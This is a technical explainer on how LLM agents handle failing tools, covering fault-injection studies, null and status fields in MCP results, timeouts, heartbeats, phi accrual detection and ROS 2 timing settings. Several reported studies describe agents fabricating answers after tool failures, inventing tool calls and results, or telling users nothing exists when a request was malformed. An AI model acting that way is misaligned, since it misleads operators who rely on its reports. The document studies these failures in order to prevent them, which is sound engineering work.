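The damage also depended on how much the task needed outside data. Scores fell by 97% on a task that used live data about games, but by 19% on a unit conversion task. In one run, an agent did all the conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its choice of tools. Agents gave plausible answers without tool evidence in 6% of the runs with faults and nearly as often in runs without them, so the faults were not the main cause. An agent can usually convert miles to kilometres from memory without harm, but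 it has to look up today's stock level.

The experiment found no detectable benefit from model size in coping with faults, but it cannot rule one out. The larger and smaller models scored about the same without faults and kept about the same share of that score with them. The estimated difference between these shares was less than one percentage point, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 39 points in favour of the smaller model to 37 points in favour of the larger one. The experiment also covered only two models, both from the same family.

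The evidence that the framework matters is only suggestive. LangChain agents lost 4.26 points under faults. The MCP-Bench loop lost 0.93 points more than LangChain agents, and the OpenAI kit lost 0.84 more. The confidence intervals for both differences reach almost to zero or past it, and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The frameworks also had different numbers of faults because some made more tool calls. The average run had 8.6 faults in the MCP-Bench loop, 2.3 in LangChain and 1.8 in the OpenAI kit. More faults could explain the extra loss in the MCP-Bench loop, but not in the OpenAI kit, which had the fewest. Differences in how the frameworks handle errors may contribute. After a failure, the MCP-Bench loop tended to try a different tool, while agents in the other two more often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer.

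### Correct results that agents do not use

An agent can also fail when its tools work. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that required a tool call. The tool always returned a value chosen to differ from the one a model would probably remember. A model passed if it called the tool and used that value in its answer. Another 250 questions needed no tool and tested whether the model would call one anyway.

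The best model, Grok-4.3, passed on 86.3% of the questions that required a tool. It failed to call the tool on 11.8%, ignored the tool's result on 1.7% and added invented information on 0.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini each passed on about 79%. Skipped calls were the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which ignored the result on 30.4% of the questions. An agent that skips the call and answers from memory will not find out whether the tool is down.

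Models ignored tool results much more often in some subjects than in others, a difference that averages across subjects hide. Among the 17 models that rarely made unnecessary calls, Soni found that the median rate of ignored results was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. These figures come from a simple rule-based check, which can mistake a correct paraphrase for an ignored result. The finance questions were about figures such as share prices, for which a model may have memorized a plausible older value.

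Soni's test rewards agents for accepting a value that contradicts what they expect, while Kraishan's corrupted results reward them for questioning one. Making a model more suspicious of surprising values could therefore improve its results on one test and worsen them on the other. If a tool returns a share price 40% higher than the model would have predicted, the market may have risen or the tool may be faulty, and the agent needs a second source to tell which.

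### Whether reasoning helps

Experimental results appear to conflict on the value of reasoning. Kraishan compared reasoning models, which work through a problem internally before they reply, with standard versions from the same family on the same tasks and faults. Across 450 pairs of runs, the reasoning models treated the fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both types recovered at about the same rate.

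Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before each action. Fabrication increased for all four models, rising from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The share of correct answers barely changed, so nearly all of the extra fabrications replaced honest failures, which fell from 37.1% to about 29%.

These results can both be true because the comparisons differ. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same model with and without written reasoning. Kraishan's prompt told all the models to work step by step, so the standard versions could also reason in writing. The reasoning versions had an additional internal stage of up to 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Some reasoning before each action may protect against fabrication, and a longer internal stage may add little.

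The studies also measured different outcomes. Kraishan judged detection by what the agent wrote after the result, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it. A reasoning model might identify the problem internally and change its plan without comment. The higher rate of changed actions is consistent with this but does not prove it, since agents also change their plans for other reasons. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer, so an agent that avoided bad data without saying so still got credit.

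Kraishan's result also rests mainly on one model family. The reasoning version of Qwen3 noticed faults 16.6 points less often than the non-reasoning version. The difference for Claude was 6.2 points, but it was no longer statistically significant in another version of the analysis. The difference for DeepSeek was 4.0 points, which could be due to chance. To settle the question, researchers would need to grade the same models' final answers with no reasoning, brief written reasoning and extended internal reasoning.

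### Results for newer models

Most of the models in these experiments were much weaker than the strongest available in late 2026. Kaynar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, one of the leading models, only to grade the answers.

In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) tested Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as agents that had to read files in GitLab, a system for managing software projects, then create an issue, write a report and check the result. The faults included requests that never reached GitLab and completed changes whose confirmation got lost on the way back. Gupta planned 96 runs for each model with the harness's automatic recovery and no further feedback. Both models brought GitLab to the correct final state in every observed run in which the task was possible. There were 84 such runs for Opus 5.5 and 83 for Sol, which also had one run with an unknown outcome. The much older GPT-4o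 mini did so in 67.

This result is better than any in the three main experiments, but the test was easier. The prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, so the agent only had to carry out the steps. The harness also handled part of the recovery, and Gupta did not run these models without that help, so the results do not show how well they would recover on their own.

In an earlier experiment with Sol, Gupta compared a neutral reminder with advice that listed the unfinished steps. Sol did worse with the advice in 17 of 215 pairs of runs and better in none. All 17 occurred during bursts of server errors.

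Newer models also seem more likely to admit that they lack a tool. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 84.8% on requests that depend on a capability the model does not have, compared with 61.8% for Haiku 4.5, the best of the earlier models. Earlier models often invented a tool call and its result. However, the tool in this test is missing from the start and does not fail halfway through a task.

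Neither set of tests shows whether the newest models would question a sales table with half its data missing. Gupta did not test plausible partial data, the fault that caused the most fabrication in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest overall fabrication rate in that experiment, but it still fabricated an answer in 27.2% of its runs with this fault.

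## Telling missing data from an empty result

An operator will order more of an item if told that the warehouse has run out, but will wait if told that the stock database is down. The agent can report which has happened only if the tool's reply distinguishes the two, and many replies do not. An empty reply contains no misleading numbers, unlike an incomplete sales table, but the agent can still wrongly conclude from it that the item is out of stock.

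### Four meanings of an empty list

Suppose the warehouse agent asks the stock database which bays hold item K-310 and receives an empty list. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Nothing matches.** The database searched every bay and found no pallets of this item.
- **The query failed.** Another program had locked the table, and software along the way replaced the error with an empty list.
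- **The agent may not see the data.** Some databases leave out rows that a login has no right to read, and return no error.
- **Something cut the answer off.** The search hit a time or size limit before it reached a bay with the item.

Only the first explanation justifies telling the operator that the item is out of stock. The second often comes from a few lines of code in the harness or the tool server:

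```python
try:
    bays = stock_database.find(item)
except Exception:
    bays = []
```

An exception is the signal a program raises when an operation fails. The last two lines catch it and substitute an empty list. Programmers do this to prevent crashes, and on a web page the result may be a harmless blank space. But an agent treats the empty list as a fact about the stock. In the TypeScript kit for MCP, the programmer would do better not to catch the exception. According to Model Context Protocol, the kit converts almost any exception in a tool into a result marked as an error, with the exception's message as its text.

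### Requests that a server misunderstands

An empty list can also mean that the server misinterpreted the request. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four requests to a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. The service returned the web's standard success code for all four.

| Job level requested | Company size requested | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
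| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | none given | 160,884 |

The service's only term for vice presidents is "vp", so the longer term matched nobody. The size range also needs a comma. When the service received a hyphen instead, it ignored the size and returned as many records as a request with no size. That reply is harder to question than the empty one because it is large and looks normal.

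The researchers then sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. All 111 bad requests produced an error when the schema listed the permitted values in a form that software can check. When only a written description gave the rule, 44 of 61 failed silently. A checking program at Monid, an intermediary with which the researchers are affiliated, raised 110 of the 111 errors before the requests reached a vendor. The result therefore shows much more about what a checker can enforce than about how carefully vendors treat bad requests.

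Li and colleagues also ran twelve models as agents on such services. In 94 runs, the agent ended up with zero records because it used a term the service did not accept. In 41% of these runs it told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. Agents tried another term in 11 runs and never found one that worked. Adding the accepted terms to the schema cut bad requests from 88 out of 88 to 0 out of 89.

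For agents without such a schema, the paper recommends repeating the query without the filter. This shows whether the service has any records, but a service with 160,884 records may still have none in one category. To tell whether the category is empty or the filter term is invalid, the agent can check the term against the list of accepted terms. A good error message can supply that list, and Model Context Protocol's *input validation errors as tool execution errors* explains that a model that sees such a message can correct its request.

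### Fields that keep the difference

A tool can keep these cases apart if every result carries five fields:

- **Status** records whether the query worked and, if not, why. Useful labels are ok, partial, not found, denied and failed.
- **Value** holds the answer, or null, a marker for "unknown" that software cannot mistake for a number or a piece of text.
- **Time of measurement** is when the source made the observation, which may be long before the reply.
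- **Source** names the database, sensor or stored copy that supplied the value.
- **Completeness** gives the number of rows in the reply and the number that exist.

The null state needs its own marker because the usual substitutes look like data. Programmers use sentinel values, which are ordinary values such as 0, −1 or an empty string, to represent missing data. Suppose three bays hold 12 pallets, an unknown number and 9 pallets. If the tool writes the unknown as 0, the total is 21. If it writes −1, the total is 20, and if it repeats the bay's last known value of 30, the total is 51. Each total looks like a real count, but the data show only that there are at least 21 pallets. Null alone does not solve this, because a sum in a SQL database query skips null values and returns 21 with no warning. The completeness field shows that the total covers only two of the three bays.

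The tool must check completeness against a count from a source that the same fault does not affect. If a login has access to only 500 rows of a larger table, a count made with that login will also be 500, and the reply will appear complete.

### A failure report in the place of a measurement

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, failed after a computer treated diagnostic data as measurements. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) describes two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby. A shared line, the data bus, carried their data to an on-board computer that steered the engine nozzles.

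The breakdown began about 37 seconds into the flight sequence:

1. In both units, the software tried to convert a number related to horizontal movement into a format that was too small for it, which raised an exception.
2. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by indicating the failure on the data bus, storing the details and shutting down its processor. Both units shut down.
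3. The on-board computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had already failed. Part of the data from the active unit was now a diagnostic bit pattern, and the computer interpreted it as flight data.
4. The computer turned the nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket swung to more than 20 degrees from the oncoming air, the boosters tore away, and the rocket destroyed itself.

The active unit had detected its own fault, but the on-board computer used the diagnostic output as if it were a measurement. Requiring the computer to check a status field first could have kept that output from affecting the steering. The rocket would probably still have been lost, because it had no other source of orientation data.

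The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that the units could have continued to send their best estimates. The calculation that failed belonged to an alignment function that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, includes the rule that no sensor may stop sending "best-effort data". This seems to conflict with the advice to return null, but a result with separate value and status fields can satisfy both. The value field carries the estimate and the status field marks it as one, because an unmarked estimate would be no better than an old value presented as new. A receiver that can wait may then reject the estimate, while a rocket in flight can use it.

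### Correct images with the wrong times

A measurement can also have the right value but the wrong timestamp. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, written by the chief pilot of the small Mars helicopter Ingenuity, describes the helicopter's sixth flight in May 2021. Ingenuity estimated its motion from sensors of acceleration and rotation. Small errors in these estimates add up, so a camera took 30 pictures of the ground each second to correct them. For each picture, the software used the timestamp to predict where rocks and sand ripples should appear, and treated any difference from where they did appear as an error in its motion estimate.

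About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch lost one of Ingenuity's pictures and gave every later picture an inaccurate timestamp. If each timestamp was off by the gap between two pictures, a thirtieth of a second, the helicopter would have moved about 13 centimetres in that time at its speed of 4 metres a second. The software kept correcting for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter rocked back and forth, at times by more than 20 degrees.

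It still landed safely, within about 5 metres of its target. NASA credits a control system built to tolerate timing errors and a design decision to ignore the camera in the last phase of landing. Losing one picture did little harm by itself, since the next would have arrived a thirtieth of a second later.

The device that makes a measurement should therefore attach the time it was made, and every program that passes the measurement on should leave that time unchanged. In the warehouse, the cache that kept returning cart 7's old position could easily have stamped each reply with the current time, which would have made the old position look new on every request.

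### Five replies to one stock query

At 10:00, the warehouse agent asks how many pallets of item K-310 are in stock. The database has one row for each of 1,240 bays. With the five fields, the possible replies look like this:

| Reply | Fields | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Zero units | ok; 0 pallets; measured 10:00; stock database; 1,240 of 1,240 rows | The database recorded no pallets at 10:00, so the agent may report the item as out of stock. |
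| No such item | not found; null; checked 10:00; item list; searched in full | The item list has no K-310. The number may be wrong, and the agent has learned nothing about stock. |
| Query failed | failed, table locked; null; no time; stock database; no row count | The stock level is unknown. Earlier figures are neither confirmed nor refuted. |
| Old value | ok; 300 pallets; measured 09:20; stored copy; 1,240 of 1,240 rows | The warehouse had 300 pallets at 09:20. The present number may differ. |
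| Part of the rows | partial; 180 pallets; measured 10:00; stock database; 500 of 1,240 rows | The warehouse has at least 180 pallets. The agent should request the other 740 rows. |

The minimum in the last row holds because a bay cannot contain fewer than zero pallets. If the rows recorded deliveries and withdrawals instead, the missing rows could lower the total, so the agent could conclude nothing about it.

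The faster the stock can change, the less useful the 40-minute-old value is. Suppose each of the twelve carts can move two pallets every five minutes. In 40 minutes they can move at most 12 × 8 × 2 = 192 pallets, so the stock is now between 108 and 492. The agent can safely promise a customer 100 pallets but not 200. Its notes of the loads it has ordered since 09:20 would narrow the range.

### What MCP provides

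The MCP revision of July 2026 is still the current one, and Model Context Protocol has set 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next. It covers some of the five fields for the result of a tool call:

| Field | What the protocol offers | What it leaves to the tool's author |
|---|---|---|
| Status | An error flag, and separate protocol errors for faults such as an unknown tool | Labels for denied, not found or partial |
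| Value | Structured content, which may be any JSON value, including null, and an optional schema for it | Whether the schema allows null |
| Time of measurement | An optional modification date on each piece of content | Supplying the date, and making sure it is the time of measurement |
| Source | The name and version of the server, which the protocol does not verify | Where the server got the data |
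| Completeness | No field | Both row counts |

JSON is a common text format for structured data. A tool's author can add the missing fields to the structured content, as in this version of the partial reply:

```json
{
  "status": "partial",
  "value": 180,
  "measured_at": "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z",
  "source": "stock database",
  "rows_returned": 500,
  "rows_total": 1240
}
```

The Model Context Protocol recommends repeating structured content as ordinary text for older clients. If a harness passes only the text to the model, the model would not see a status that appears only in the structured content.

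Every result in the protocol now has a result type, usually "complete", which can be mistaken for a sign that no data is missing. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines "complete" to mean that the request succeeded and the result holds its final content. A tool that returns 500 of 1,240 rows can correctly use the label, because it needs no further input and will send nothing more. The list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026) also introduces a required hint about how long a client may reuse a response, but the hint applies to lists and stored resources, not tool calls.

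A strict schema can lead a tool's author to use sentinel values. The specification's example is a weather tool whose schema requires a temperature, a description and a humidity, with both measurements as numbers. If only the humidity sensor breaks, the tool cannot return the temperature with a null humidity. The author has to report the whole call as an error or fill in a false humidity, such as 0, which would pass the schema check. A schema that accepts either a number or null for each measurement avoids the problem.

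### Giving the model a way to answer "unknown"

Fields that mark missing data help only if the model acts on them. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that agents often answered with a number even after a warning about the result. After a warning, the rate of wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2% when a short prompt permitted the answer "cannot be determined".

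*Fabrication After Tool Failure* examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. The researchers then required the model to write a line giving the retrieval status, either OK or FAILED, before each answer. With their main prompt, this reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. Instructions to check the result, without a named failure state, left the rate at 4.5% or 6.5%, depending on the wording. Adding the status line to the prompts of three existing frameworks also reduced dishonest answers, but only to between 3.6% and 6.1%.

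The harness can find the status line with a simple text search and stop an answer marked FAILED from reaching a later step as data. A missing status line is also a warning, because *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found fabrication in nearly half of the responses that omitted it.

### What the extra fields cost

The partial reply above takes several dozen tokens, while a bare number takes one or two. Over fifty calls, the difference could reach a few thousand tokens of the model's context. The harness can save most of these by checking the fields itself and giving the model one sentence, such as "180 pallets in the first 500 of 1,240 bays at 10:00". Omitting fields when all is well also saves tokens but is riskier, because software tends to treat a missing field as a sign that nothing went wrong. For example, the Go project's code for an earlier version of MCP treats a result without an error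 flag as a success.

Each status also needs its own handling. Five labels across the warehouse's twelve interfaces give 60 combinations to handle and test, and Amazon's support site failed on a combination that its designers had not covered. To reduce the work, the harness treats any status it does not recognise as unknown by default. MCP similarly requires clients to treat an unrecognised result type as invalid.

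The most serious drawback is that the agent may stop too often. If 2% of good results wrongly came back as unknown and the agent gave up each time, it would abandon 64% of tasks that need fifty calls (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). An unknown value should therefore block only the steps that depend on it, and the age limit for a value should depend on the decision it is used for. A general rule against values older than five minutes would have stopped the agent from promising 100 pallets, even though the old value supported that promise.

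It is still unclear how often a status line causes unnecessary stops. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* tested only unusable results, so it could not show how often a model would mark good data as FAILED. A builder who adds such a line should run the agent with working tools and count the good results it rejects.

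## Detecting an interface that has stopped responding

A tool that has not answered after ten seconds may be busy or may have crashed, and the two look the same from outside. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, note that nothing can tell a crashed program from a very slow one if messages and computations can take any length of time. Every detector therefore needs a point at which it starts to treat silence as failure. Setting that point too early means giving up on healthy services, while setting it too late leaves an agent waiting for a reply that will not come or a cart driving without supervision. Hangs and delays made up about a tenth of the failures in the MCP bug reports.

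### Keeping time outside the model

A model does not run while it waits for a tool result, so the harness has to time the call. Instructing the model to give up on the stock database after 30 seconds has no effect during the call. When the time limit passes, the harness stops waiting and gives the model an explicit error, such as "no reply from the stock database after 6 seconds". In Kraishan's experiment, agents noticed explicit errors about nine times in ten. The message should include the elapsed time because the model has no other way to know how long the call took.

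Iannillo and colleagues injected faults in which the reply never came, and they stopped every task after 3,000 seconds so that these runs would end. A 50-minute limit suits an experiment but is much too long for a warehouse.

### Choosing a time limit

A builder can set the timeout for each tool from its measured response times. Suppose the stock database answers 99% of successful queries within 2 seconds and 99.9% within 6 seconds. A 2-second timeout would cut off 1% of successful queries, so about 39% of tasks with fifty queries would have at least one false timeout (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A 6-second timeout would reduce that share to about 5%, but the agent would wait three times as long whenever the database is down.

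If the harness stops waiting for the database after 2 seconds, its log of reply times contains no slower replies, and the database appears faster than it is. The harness should therefore also record when late replies arrive, even though it no longer uses them. A single time limit rarely works for all tools, because a position request should take milliseconds while a call to the model provider may take minutes.

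Timeouts interact when one service calls another. Suppose the harness calls a route planner, the planner queries the stock database, and the database contacts the login service, which has crashed. If all three callers allow ten seconds, the harness's timeout expires first because it started first. The harness then reports that the planner failed, although the planner was only waiting. Retries make this worse because if each of the three callers tries three times, one request from the agent can lead to 27 calls to the login service.

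A shared deadline avoids both problems. The harness gives the planner ten seconds. The planner uses two, keeps one for its reply and gives the database the other seven, which the database divides in the same way. The innermost limit now expires first, so an error that names the login service can travel back before the harness stops waiting. No caller starts a retry that it has no time to finish. Passing on the remaining time is safer than passing on a clock time, because the computers' clocks may differ.

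### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

A timeout detects a failure only when the agent makes a call. To detect failures between calls, the two ends can exchange heartbeats, regular messages whose only purpose is to show that the sender is still running. The receiver often checks for them with a watchdog timer, a countdown that each heartbeat resets and that raises an alarm if it reaches zero. The watchdog has to run separately from whatever it watches, because a timer inside the harness would stop if the harness did.

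Suppose the harness sends each moving cart a heartbeat every second over the wireless network that carries its orders. The watchdog is on the cart, because a harness that has lost contact with a cart cannot tell it to stop. The network loses 2% of heartbeats at random, so an alarm after a single miss would go off 1,728 times in 24 hours of driving. The builder can instead wait for several misses in a row. For three misses, the expected number of false alarms is:

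86,400 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.7 a day

| Misses in a row before the alarm | False alarms per cart per day | Distance travelled before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 3.0 m |
| 3 | 0.7 | 4.5 m |
| 4 | 0.014 | 6.0 m |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 7.5 m |

The distances are for the worst case, in which the link fails just after a heartbeat arrives, and they exclude braking. Waiting for one more miss makes false alarms fifty times rarer but lets the cart travel another 1.5 metres. With twelve carts, the three-miss rule produces about eight false alarms a day, and the five-miss rule about one in 300 days. But five misses are too many if the carts need to stop within six metres.

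More frequent heartbeats may help. With five a second and an alarm after five misses, the cart travels only 1.5 metres before the alarm, and the same formula gives 0.0014 false alarms a day. But the false-alarm figure relies even more on the assumption that losses are independent, because the same obstacle is more likely to block heartbeats a fifth of a second apart than heartbeats a second apart.

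### When losses come in bursts

On real networks, one lost message is often followed by another. Suppose the warehouse network still loses 2% of heartbeats, but half of all losses are followed by another loss. The 1,728 daily losses then form 864 runs. A quarter of these runs last for at least three heartbeats, so the three-miss rule raises 216 alarms a day instead of 0.7. One in sixteen lasts for at least five, so the five-miss rule raises 54 a day instead of 0.0003.

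Hayashibara and colleagues measured how heartbeats get lost on an ordinary internet connection. For one week in April 2004, a computer in Switzerland sent about ten heartbeats a second to one in Japan, nearly six million in total. Only 0.4% were lost, but 48 bursts of consecutive losses were at least 34 heartbeats long, or about three and a half seconds. The longest burst lasted about two minutes, even though neither computer failed during the week.

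If the Swiss computer had sent one heartbeat a second, each of those 48 bursts would have set off a three-miss alarm, or almost seven alarms a day. If the losses had been independent, the same 0.4% loss rate would have produced one alarm in about six months. Builders should record the lengths of the gaps on their own network, because the average loss rate is a poor guide to them.

Whether such an alarm is false depends on what it is meant to detect. All 48 alarms would have been false if they were meant to show that the computer in Switzerland had crashed. For a cart, a two-minute gap is a real loss of the link, because no stop order could reach the cart during that time.

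### A level of suspicion

A fixed timeout gives a yes-or-no answer and does not adapt when the network gets slower. The detector that Hayashibara and colleagues designed, called phi accrual, outputs a number that rises the longer a heartbeat is overdue:

φ = −log₁₀(1 − F(t))

Here *t* is the time since the last heartbeat, and *F(t)* is the estimated probability that the next one arrives within that time. The detector keeps a window of recent intervals between heartbeats, 1,000 in most of the experiments, and calculates *F* from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The estimated chance that the heartbeat is merely late is 10% at φ = 1, 1% at φ = 2 and 0.1% at φ = 3.

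Suppose heartbeats arrive every second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. φ then reaches 3 about 1.6 seconds after the last heartbeat. If the network becomes less regular and the standard deviation grows to 0.5 seconds, the alarm adjusts automatically, because φ then takes about 2.5 seconds to reach 3.

Different parts of a system can also respond to the same φ at different thresholds. In the paper's example, a program hands out jobs to several workers. At a low φ it sends a worker no new jobs, at a moderate φ it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high φ it removes the worker from its list. The program can therefore act early while saving more disruptive steps for when it has stronger evidence of a failure.

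The probabilities depend on a normal distribution, which describes small delays much better than lost messages. In the Swiss–Japanese data, single lost heartbeats caused false suspicions until the threshold reached 8 to 12. In theory, a threshold of 8 is wrong once in 100 million times, but single heartbeats were routinely lost. Builders should therefore choose thresholds from recorded data and not treat φ as a literal probability.

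The detector's advantage is flexibility. On the same data, it was about as accurate as an older adaptive detector, which adds a fixed safety margin to the predicted arrival time. Apache Pekko's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, part of an open-source toolkit for distributed programs, uses the same formula today. In practice, users may gain little from this flexibility, because configuring the detector can be close to choosing an ordinary timeout. In *Replace the PhiAccrualDetector with a simple timeout detector*, a 2013 discussion on Assembla among developers of the Akka toolkit, one participant wrote that most use of the detector came down to adjusting a single setting, the longest acceptable pause between heartbeats.

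### A live process with old data

A heartbeat shows that a program is running but not that its data is current. When the warehouse's position program crashed at 10:00:00, the cache in front of it kept answering promptly, so no timeout would have expired. A heartbeat from the cache would also have continued.

To detect this failure, the harness must check the data's age, which is the current time minus the time of measurement. The position program calculates new values every second, so the harness could reject any position more than three seconds old. The position in the 10:00:05 reply would have been two seconds over that limit, and the harness could have marked cart 7's position as unknown five seconds before the agent sent cart 9 into its path. The check works only if the measurement time comes from the position program rather than the cache.

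If the two computers' clocks disagree, a counter can do the same job. The position program adds one to it after each calculation, and the harness raises an alarm if two requests a few seconds apart return the same count.

When data changes rarely, the age of a single record is a poor test of whether updates are still arriving. A pallet count from last night may still be correct if nobody has touched the bay. The harness should instead check when the stock database last processed an update from any cart. If that was an hour ago and the carts are busy, updates have probably stopped arriving.

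### Timing rules in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the client responsible for most of the timekeeping. *Cancellation* (2026), part of the protocol's July 2026 revision, recommends a timeout for every request, adjustable for each one. When the timeout expires, the client should cancel the request, stop waiting and ignore any later reply. If the server is a local program that communicates through standard input and output (stdio), the client has to send a cancellation message. Over HTTP, it closes the response stream.

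Under the Model Context Protocol, a server must treat any disconnection over HTTP as a cancellation, so a brief network fault can end a request that the client still wants. The client then has to send the request again under a new identifier, because a revision of the protocol removed the means of resuming a broken stream. Cancelling does not guarantee that the work stops, since the server may already have finished or may be unable to cancel the request. If an order to a cart times out, the agent therefore does not know whether the cart received it.

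A client can ask for progress reports during a long request. The server may choose not to send any, so their absence doesn't prove that it has stopped responding. If it does send them, the Model Context Protocol requires the progress value to increase each time. The client may restart its timeout after each report but should still enforce a maximum total wait, since a faulty server could send rising numbers forever.

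Earlier versions of MCP also had ping, a request that either side could send to check that the other was responding. The July 2026 revision removed it. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025), the proposal behind the change, argues that any normal call proves the server is alive, and that the connection has its own checks, such as HTTP keep-alive messages. This is reasonable for an agent that calls its tools constantly, but an agent that may need a tool urgently after an hour without using it has to make its own test call. The harness can use the discovery request, which every server must support, but a reply shows only that the server program is running. To check a database behind the server, the harness needs to send a harmless query that reads from it.

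The standard request metadata that Hefner and Roth list does not include a deadline, so builders who want nested calls to share one have to pass the remaining time themselves, for example as an ordinary tool argument.

The official TypeScript kit interprets a server's silence differently depending on the connection. Its client can send a test request to find out which version of the protocol a server uses. According to Model Context Protocol, if a stdio server does not reply in time, the client assumes that it is an older server, because some of those never answer unfamiliar requests. Over HTTP, the client reports the same silence as a timeout.

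### Deadlines and liveliness in ROS 2

Robots need checks on data that arrives continuously. ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source software for robots, connects programs called nodes, which publish messages on named topics such as a cart's position. Other nodes subscribe to the topics they need. ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings* describes several time limits for these messages:

| Setting | What it checks | What it can miss |
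|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The time between messages on a topic | A node that keeps publishing the same old value |
| Automatic liveliness | Whether the sending node still seems to be running | A node that runs but has stopped doing useful work |
| Manual liveliness | Whether the sender has published on this topic, or declared itself alive, within a set time | A sender that declares itself alive while its calculation is stuck |
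| Lifespan | The age of each message, dropping those that are too old | An old value with a new timestamp |

With automatic liveliness, a message from any of a node's publishers counts as a sign that all of them are working, so a dead position feed can go unnoticed while the same node's camera feed still works. *ROS QoS* (Burek, 2019), the design document for these settings, recommends the automatic option only for detecting the failure of a whole process. The deadline check can also miss a problem at the receiving end, because it counts a message as on time once the communication software has received it, even if the application is too busy to read it.

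A copy of the warehouse's crashed position service could pass all four checks. If its cache published the last known positions every second, it would meet the deadline and both kinds of liveliness. Lifespan would not catch the old positions by default, because the communication software sets the timestamp when it publishes them. For lifespan to work, the cache would have to supply the original measurement time.

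These checks do nothing until a developer sets a duration, because the default is usually infinite. Setting a duration on only one side can block all the data. For example, if a subscriber requests a message at least every two seconds and the publisher has no deadline set, ROS 2 treats the two as incompatible and does not connect them. Both sides can receive an event that reports the mismatch, but an application that does not handle it just gets no messages. Expired messages also disappear without an error, so a subscriber with a lifespan setting should have a deadline too, provided the publisher offers one.

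### Long jobs and sub-agents that stop without a message

Some jobs take too long for one request. *Tasks*, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets a server return a task identifier at once and finish the work later. The client then checks the status at intervals the server suggests. The client should save the identifier in permanent storage so that it can resume checking if it crashes.

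Under this arrangement, a client can easily mistake a responding server for a running job. If the program doing the work has crashed but the server has not detected it, each status request still returns "working". The extension's only safeguard is an optional time limit, after which the client may abandon the task. With the five-second polling interval and one-hour limit used in one of the specification's examples, the server could return "working" 720 times for a job that crashed at the start. Tasks do not support MCP's progress reports, but each status includes the time of the last update. A server can make this time useful by changing it only when the job completes a piece of work. The client also needs to check tasks marked "completed", because that status includes tool calls that returned an error.

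An agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, another agent with its own loop. The sub-agent may crash, run out of steps or wait for a tool that never responds. The main agent's model cannot detect this because it is waiting for the sub-agent, so the main agent's harness has to monitor the sub-agent.

Suppose a sub-agent recounts the pallets in all 1,240 bays from camera images, at four seconds a bay. The job takes about 83 minutes, so a builder might set a two-hour deadline. If the sub-agent gets stuck on the tenth bay, the harness will not detect the problem for nearly two hours. Heartbeats would reveal a crash within seconds, but they would continue if the sub-agent kept requesting the same image. A rule that at least one new bay must appear in the results every minute catches both failures, and the harness can apply it without calling the model. The sub-agent's harness should also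 send a final message however the job ends, including when it hits a step limit, so that the main harness can tell whether a silent sub-agent has finished.

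## Checking answers that arrive but may be wrong

A prompt reply with a recent timestamp can still contain a wrong value. To catch the error, the harness or the model must compare the value with something else, such as a fixed limit, an earlier reading, another sensor or a fresh calculation. The checks below are listed roughly in order of the resources they require, starting with the least. A builder can apply the least demanding checks to every result and keep the others for decisions that could cause harm.

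| Check | Warehouse error it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type and range | A cart position of −1 metres | A wrong position inside the aisle |
| Earlier values | A cart that jumps 40 metres in five seconds | A position that stays the same or drifts slowly |
| Second source | An old position for a moving cart | Which source is wrong, and any fault that affects both |
| Vote among three | The same error, and which source made it | A fault that two sources share |
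| Recomputation | A wrong total for the pallets in several bays | Missing or false rows in the data |

Recomputation comes last because it can mean fetching the raw data again and repeating the whole job. If the rows are already in the agent's context, though, adding them up takes almost no work.

### Limits and earlier values

Writing range rules by hand for hundreds of tools takes a lot of work. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, generated rules automatically from 400 fault-free workflows in less than two seconds, without calling a language model. Their program kept any pattern that had always held, such as a number being positive or a reply repeating an identifier from the request. In the warehouse, the identifier rule would catch a reply about bay 41 to a question about bay 14.

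In tests with injected faults, the rules flagged 79.6% of the wrong results that came without an error message and 1.39% of the correct ones. An earlier version that checked only the format flagged 55% of the wrong results and 18% of the correct ones. Even at the lower false-alarm rate, a task with fifty calls has about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9861⁵⁰ ≈ 0.50), so the program leaves the result in place and adds a warning with a list of other tools the agent could try. Across four models, these warnings raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate comparison, a warning without the list of tools did no better than no warning.

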